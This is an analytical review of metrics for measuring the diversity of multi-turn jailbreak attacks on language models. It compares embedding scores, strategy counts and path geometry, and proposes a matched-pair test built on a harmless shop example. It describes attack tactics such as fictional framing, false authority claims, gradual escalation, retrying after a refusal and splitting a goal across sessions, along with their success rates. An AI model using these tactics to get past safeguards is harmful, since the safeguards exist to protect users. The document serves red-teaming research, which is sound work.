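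If the fictional framing, the direct request and the false claim in the shop example are labelled as strategies and small talk is left unlabelled, P, Q and R have the same distribution, half fiction and half direct request. T is half fiction and half false claim, and its divergence from P is 0.5 bits. Comparing distributions works well for R and T but ignores the order of escalation, which is the only difference between P and Q.

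### Strategy counts and embedding scores

To evaluate the attackers, Song and colleagues switched to a separate list of 397 narrower strategies. An encoder finds the 20 strategies closest to each turn, and GPT-4o-mini chooses among them, again providing quotations. Each strategy counts once per successful conversation, however often it occurs.

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show new strategies. To correct for this, the researchers put each attacker's successful attacks in random order, counted the distinct strategies seen so far after each attack, and averaged the counts over 80 orders. Ecologists use the same method to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

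At the same number of successful HarmBench attacks, CoFiBreak showed 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For these two attackers, the strategy counts agree well with the across-intent embedding scores on HarmBench after erasure, where CoFiBreak's score is 1.8 times SEMA's.

Strategy counts and embedding scores rank CoFiBreak and TROJail differently. CoFiBreak showed more strategies than TROJail against all three targets, at every number of successes that both reached, but TROJail has slightly higher embedding scores on HarmBench. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the embedding scores are close and TROJail had few successes. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on only 7% of the goals in ten attempts.

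Counting the strategies within each conversation produces a larger disagreement with the embedding scores. The table compares the two measures for the six attackers whose strategies the researchers labelled.

| Attacker | Strategies per conversation, list of 397 | Strategies per conversation, grouped into 7 | HarmBench, across, erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 3.07 | 1.87 | 0.363 |
| TROJail | 2.91 | 1.90 | 0.366 |
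| SEMA | 2.67 | 1.77 | 0.197 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 0.320 |
| X-Teaming | 1.56 | 1.14 | 0.289 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.343 |

SEMA ranks third by strategies per conversation and last by embedding score, while AutoDAN-Turbo ranks the reverse. The rankings can differ because an attacker can combine the same three strategies in every conversation, or use a single strategy each time but keep changing it. AutoDAN-Turbo and Jailbreak-R1 also send only one message, which leaves less room to combine strategies.

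The strategy counts also have weaknesses. Each labelling mistake can add a strategy that the attacker never used, and a count of distinct strategies gives that mistake as much weight as a strategy that occurs a hundred times. Some entries in the list describe what an attacker asks for, such as suppliers of illicit goods. An attacker that succeeds on more kinds of goal may therefore be credited with more strategies without changing its approach. This could explain part of CoFiBreak's lead, since it succeeded on 53% of the HarmBench goals against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 25% for SEMA.

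### What changes the score

A further experiment helps show what affects the embedding score. Song and colleagues had rewarded CoFiBreak for unusual strategies and for content unlike that of other attacks, but only when an attack passed a success threshold. They then removed or replaced one part at a time and tested each version with five attacks on each of 30 HarmBench goals. The diversity scores are within-intent scores without erasure.

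| Version | Success per attempt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No content reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Content reward without intent erasure | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| Content reward based on word sequences | 60.7% | 0.260 |
| 20 strategy categories instead of 7 | 70.7% | 0.229 |
| No success threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

Removing the strategy reward lowered the diversity score by 9%, while removing the content reward lowered it by 32%. This suggests that the score is much more sensitive to changes in persona, framing, format and wording than to changes in named strategies. The comparison somewhat favours the content reward, because both that reward and the score use distances between embeddings. But the result fits the first experiment, in which changing the strategy moved embeddings only a little.

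Results from two other versions also suggest this. An attacker rewarded for using different word sequences scored as high as one rewarded for distance between embeddings, so new wording may be enough to raise the score. The diversity score fell when the strategy reward distinguished 20 categories instead of 7. If the score mainly reflected the range of strategies, one would expect it to rise or at least stay the same.

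Leaving intent erasure out of the content reward lowered diversity to 0.220, even though the diversity score used unerased embeddings. With the intent still present, the reward may have been less sensitive to the differences an attacker could control.

The version without a success threshold had the highest diversity and the lowest success rate, so some of the extra variety among its conversations may be intent drift.

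Each version has only one reported result, from 150 attacks, and retraining the same version might change its score by a few hundredths. The drop from 0.259 to 0.235 could therefore be partly chance. It is harder to attribute the drop to 0.177, or the fall in the success rate from 67% to 41%, to chance.

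## Whether the scores tell escalation paths apart

A diversity score can rise because an attacker changes its wording, its goals or the way its conversations develop. Only the last is a change of escalation path. Checking whether a score reflects such changes first requires a definition of when two conversations take the same path.

### Order, pace and response to refusal

Three properties cover most of what a red-teamer would mean by a path:

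- Order is the sequence of moves, such as small talk, then a fictional framing, then a direct request.
- Pace is the number of turns the attacker spends on each move.
- Response to refusal is what the attacker does after the target says no, such as repeating the request, softening it or trying another strategy. For an agent, the equivalent is its reaction to an error or a denied permission.

In the shop example, P and Q differ in order, and P and R differ in pace. Two users who send identical messages can still differ in how they respond to refusal, because that depends on the chatbot's replies, which the example leaves out.

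The table shows which properties each representation can register.

| Representation | Order | Pace | Response to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-transcript embedding | Weakly, within the window | Weakly | Only if the replies fit |
| Average of turn embeddings | No | Slightly | No |
| Distribution of strategy labels | No | Slightly | No |
| Same-turn distance | Yes | Yes, but exaggerated | Only with replies |
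| Dynamic time warping | Yes | Hardly | Only with replies |
| Edit distance between labels | Yes | Yes | Only if labels mark refusals |
| Embedded summary | If the prompt asks | If the prompt asks | If the prompt asks |
| Set of optional tools | No | No | No |

A distribution of strategy labels loses order, as an average of embeddings does, but a sequence of labels would keep it. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, unrelated to the attacker of the same name, that checks every user message for 11 signs of manipulation, including claims of authority, gradual escalation and continued pressure after a refusal. The defence uses these signs to decide how the model should answer, but a researcher could list the new signs at each turn and compare conversations by the edit distance between their lists.

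An attacker's response to refusal is the hardest property to measure because many attackers delete refused exchanges from the conversation. When a target refuses, Crescendo can remove its last message and the reply, then try again with different wording. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, analysed thousands of Crescendo attacks whose records leave out these deleted exchanges. Feng and colleagues likewise count only the messages in an attacker's final conversation. An attacker that met two refusals can therefore leave the same transcript as one that met none. Red teams that want to measure this property need to log the deleted turns too.

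### Which paths a measure should separate

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods and described four ways of organising an attack. A method can combine several of them:

- In dialogue escalation, earlier turns make a later request seem natural.
- In strategy refinement, the attacker follows or revises an explicit plan.
- In trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what it learns in one to steer the others.
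- In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

When an attacker splits an attack across several chats, a diversity measure should treat those chats as a single trajectory. If a customer asked for half the discount code in one chat and the rest in another, scoring the chats separately would count one attack as two. The record of a branching attack should include the abandoned branches, since the successful branch alone may look like an ordinary conversation.

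A measure doesn't need to separate everything the taxonomy separates. For example, an attacker with a fixed script and one that plans as it goes can send the same messages. The difference becomes visible only when they receive different replies.

Li and colleagues also tested whether order affects a target's behaviour. They preceded each harmful request with questions of known severity and kept the number of turns fixed. When the severity rose steadily, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 60% when the same levels came in random order. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 96% and 24%. Random order did as well as rising order on Mistral, and repeating mild questions did as well on two versions of Vicuna, although the paper describes rising order as the strongest on every model.

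The pace experiment compared seven schedules that ended at the same severity after four steps but rose at different speeds. Final success ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 86% to 100% on Vicuna-7B. These results are noisy, since all seven schedules begin with the same step, yet success after that step ranged from 38% to 80% on Mistral. The wider range on Llama-3 suggests that pace matters for some models, but I wouldn't trust the exact ranking of the schedules.

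The evidence on refusals is less direct. Repeating a refused request with small changes raised success by only 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once, while gradual escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points. But the two approaches also differ in their opening and message order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each responds to refusal.

These results support treating order as a major difference between paths. They also suggest that pace deserves some weight, though dynamic time warping gives it almost none.

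### One strategy sampled repeatedly, or many strategies

If named strategies were a good stand-in for paths, an attacker with a large pool of them should explore more than an attacker with only one. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in MT-JailBench. They compared two ways of writing an attacker's messages:

- Crescendo's generator always follows the same general strategy. Its variety comes from random sampling, which the researchers set to a high temperature of 1.2.
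- X-Teaming's generator draws on a pool of strategies written in advance and uses a different one in each run.

Everything else about the two attackers was the same, including the rules for revising failed messages and deciding when to retry. Each attacker made up to 15 runs at the 159 HarmBench goals, skipping any goal it had already achieved. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's improved more gradually, and the two ended with similar success rates.

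Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar messages from the same turn were across runs on the same goal. Higher values mean less diversity.

| Target | Generator | First turn | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Crescendo | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | X-Teaming | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 0.772 | 0.809 |

The pool of strategies produced more varied openings, but the advantage almost disappeared over the whole conversation.

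One reading is that the number of named strategies is a poor proxy for the number of distinct paths. A single strategy leaves the order and pace of many moves open, so repeated sampling can produce quite different conversations, and ten personas may all lead the target through the same steps. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this reading and argue that the number of named strategies isn't the decisive factor.

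The other reading is that success rates can't show whether the paths differed. Suppose an attacker repeats essentially the same conversation, which works 20% of the time because the target's replies vary at random. After 15 independent attempts at each goal, the attacker will have succeeded at least once on 96% of its goals without trying a second path.

The similarity scores don't establish whether the attackers took different escalation paths. Song and colleagues found that same-turn scores reflect intent more than strategy, so messages may become more alike as the goal becomes explicit, even if the attackers reached it by different routes. The experiment also gave both attackers the same rules for handling failed messages, which removed much of the possible difference in how they responded to refusal.

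The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without a pool of strategies, but it doesn't show that the attacker's paths are as varied as they would be with one. A more direct test would train a target to resist one generator's successful conversations, then attack it with the other generator's successful conversations. If many of these still worked, the two generators would probably have found different weaknesses.

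### The shape of a path in embedding space

Ozmen and Majumdar took a more geometric approach. They embedded each message separately and treated the conversation as a path from one point to the next. If the messages have embeddings v₁ to v_N, the path's length, displacement and directness are

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert, \qquad \eta = \frac{D}{L}$$

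Length measures how far the conversation travels in total, and displacement measures how far it ends from its start. Directness is close to 1 if the conversation heads straight for its endpoint. Other features include how much the step size varies and when unusual values occur.

In the shop example, the three basic features are the same for dialogues P, Q, R and T, with a length of 2.83, a displacement of 1.41 and a directness of 0.5. Reversing a path doesn't change these values, though some of the timing features do depend on direction. The extra small talk in R adds a step of length 0, and T ends in a different place that is equally far from the start.

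The features were meant to predict whether an attack would succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight exchanges each on four models and trained classifiers on the features. The classifiers scored 0.991 on the scale Gill and colleagues used for agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Almost all of this came from conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 exchanges on average, while every failed attack used all eight. A classifier could therefore predict the outcome by counting exchanges. Removing the count from the features didn't help, because path length grows with every exchange and provided the same information.

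To control for conversation length, the researchers kept only conversations with at least six exchanges and cut them all to six. The score fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. Under simplifying statistical assumptions, they attribute 95.1% of the original squared separation between successes and failures to length.

The remaining signal was modest but above chance. One classifier scored 0.61 even with only the first two exchanges. Using a neural encoder instead of a word-frequency one changed the scores little but changed which features were useful.

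I doubt all the remaining signal comes from the shape of the escalation. Attack success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across the four targets, and the features also cover the targets' replies, so a classifier could have relied partly on identifying which model was answering. Some of the six-exchange excerpts also include the reply in which the attack succeeded, though this can't explain the result from two exchanges. Every attack used Crescendo, so the experiment couldn't test whether the features distinguish one kind of attack from another.

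For diversity, the main lesson is that distances between path features may mostly reflect conversation length. Suppose every successful attack takes 3.3 exchanges and every failed one takes eight. If an attacker succeeds half the time, two of its attacks chosen at random differ by 2.35 exchanges on average, compared with 0.85 for an attacker that succeeds 90% of the time. The first attacker would look more diverse just because its attacks are more evenly split between successes and failures.

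Cutting conversations to the same length reduces this problem, but the six-exchange sample contains only 39% of the original conversations and excludes all the fast successes, so it loses much of the variation in pace. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without this control. For a diversity score, researchers could also compare conversations only with others of the same length and report each group separately.

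### Comparisons with human judgement

No study appears to have compared diversity scores with people's judgments of whether two red-teaming conversations take the same path. The closest evidence comes from ordinary service dialogues.

*We've had this conversation before* (Lavi, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2021) adapts edit distance to dialogues. Replacing one turn with another adds more distance if their embeddings are further apart, and a customer's turn can't be matched with an agent's. Annotators saw one dialogue and chose which of two others was more similar to it. Their choice was the closer one by edit distance in 73.3% of cases, and by the distance between averaged turn embeddings in 26.7%.

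The gap between the two methods looks larger than it is because the comparison used only cases where they disagreed, so one method had to be right whenever the other was wrong. In a random sample, the methods agreed 68.4% of the time. If the result holds for the 31.6% of cases where they disagreed, the edit distance would be ahead by about 15 percentage points overall.

People also found the task difficult. At least four of the five annotators agreed in only 229 of 500 cases (46%), and Lavi and colleagues based their figures on those cases. Random guessing would produce that much agreement in 37.5% of cases. A general question about similarity may be too vague, since one annotator may compare the topics and another the steps.

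Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (*DialFork*, 2026) avoided this problem by constructing dialogues with a known ranking. A language model first simulated 2,134 service dialogues that followed a set procedure. The researchers then replayed each one and told the agent to depart from the procedure at one of four points, for example by skipping steps or pursuing another goal. The earlier the agent departs, the further the new dialogue should be from the original.

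Thirty annotators helped check the construction by rating how well the dialogues followed the procedure, on a scale out of 100. For three of the four kinds of departure, the dialogues with the earliest departures averaged 14, those with the latest departures averaged 58, and the originals averaged 94.

The table shows how well several distances recovered the expected ranking with seven encoders. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

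| Distance | Weakest encoder | Strongest encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-transcript embedding | 0.519 | 0.747 |
| Average of turn embeddings | 0.648 | 0.762 |
| Dynamic time warping, per match | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Best match for each turn | 0.812 | 0.845 |

Whole-transcript embeddings did worst with most encoders, in line with what Jung and colleagues found for online debates. Dynamic time warping depended least on the encoder, but it didn't consistently beat a plain average.

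The best method, which Burdisso and colleagues call FlowScore, finds the most similar turn in the other dialogue for every turn. For dialogues X and Y, with n turns in X, it computes

$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad d(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{2\,m(X,Y)\,m(Y,X)}{m(X,Y)+m(Y,X)}$$

This distance ignores the order of turns, as the researchers acknowledge. The distance between P and Q is 0 because every turn in one has an exact match in the other. The method can still do well on this benchmark because an earlier departure leaves more turns without a good match. The benchmark therefore tests how much of a dialogue has changed, but not whether a method can detect that the same turns have been reordered.

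### A test with matched pairs

A test for escalation paths should change one property at a time. The table's baseline is a shop dialogue, written (a, a, b, d, c), with two turns of small talk followed by the fictional framing, the false claim to be staff and the direct request. Each row gives a second dialogue to compare with the baseline.

| What differs | Second dialogue | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
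| Wording | The same moves in other words | Near 0 |
| Intent | The same moves, but to get early access to a sale | Near 0 |
| Pace | (a, b, b, d, c) | Small |
| Order | (a, a, d, b, c) | Large |
| Response to refusal | The same messages, but the chatbot refuses the fictional framing in only one dialogue | Clearly above 0 |

A valid measure should place the order pair further apart than the pace pair, and both the pace and refusal pairs further apart than the wording and intent pairs. How the refusal pair ranks against the pace and order pairs depends on what the red team wants to learn. Someone who studies patient attackers might reasonably give pace more weight.

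The pace pair has five turns in each dialogue, so a method can't detect the difference just by counting turns. With the simplified vectors, the existing methods give these distances (each row has its own scale):

| Method | Pace pair | Order pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.14 | 0 |
| Distribution of strategy labels (small talk unlabelled), in bits | 0.02 | 0 |
| Best match for each turn | 0 | 0 |
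| Difference in path length | 0 | 0 |
| Same-turn distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dynamic time warping, total cost | 0 | 2 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 2 |

Only the last three put the order pair further apart, and dynamic time warping misses the change of pace completely.

The intent pair will probably be harder for any method that uses ordinary embeddings. Suppose again that each message is the sum of a goal vector of length 2 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 for the move. The same-turn distance is then 0.8 for the intent pair and 0.08 for the order pair, so changing the goal adds ten times as much distance as changing the order. Intent erasure should reduce this problem, and the test would show whether it does so without also removing differences between paths.

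To avoid unintended differences in real text, both dialogues in an order pair should contain the same messages, and these should make sense in either order. The dialogues in each pair should be about equally long, and the changes should come early in some pairs and late in others, to reveal truncation and position bias. If the representation includes replies, researchers should write them to fit each dialogue but keep their length and content as similar as possible.

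The result could be the share of starting dialogues for which a method ranks two pairs correctly, such as the order pair above the intent pair. Guessing would give 50%, and with 200 starting dialogues the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Researchers should report each comparison separately, because a method could do very well on pace and always fail on intent.

Human annotators should check the pairs before researchers use them to judge a method. Researchers could ask them whether the two users make the same moves, in the same order, and react to refusals in the same way, rather than which dialogues are more similar. Harmless goals such as the discount code would make annotators easier to recruit. A smaller set of real attacks should follow, with trained reviewers and complete logs, because simulated users may not react to refusals as real attackers do.
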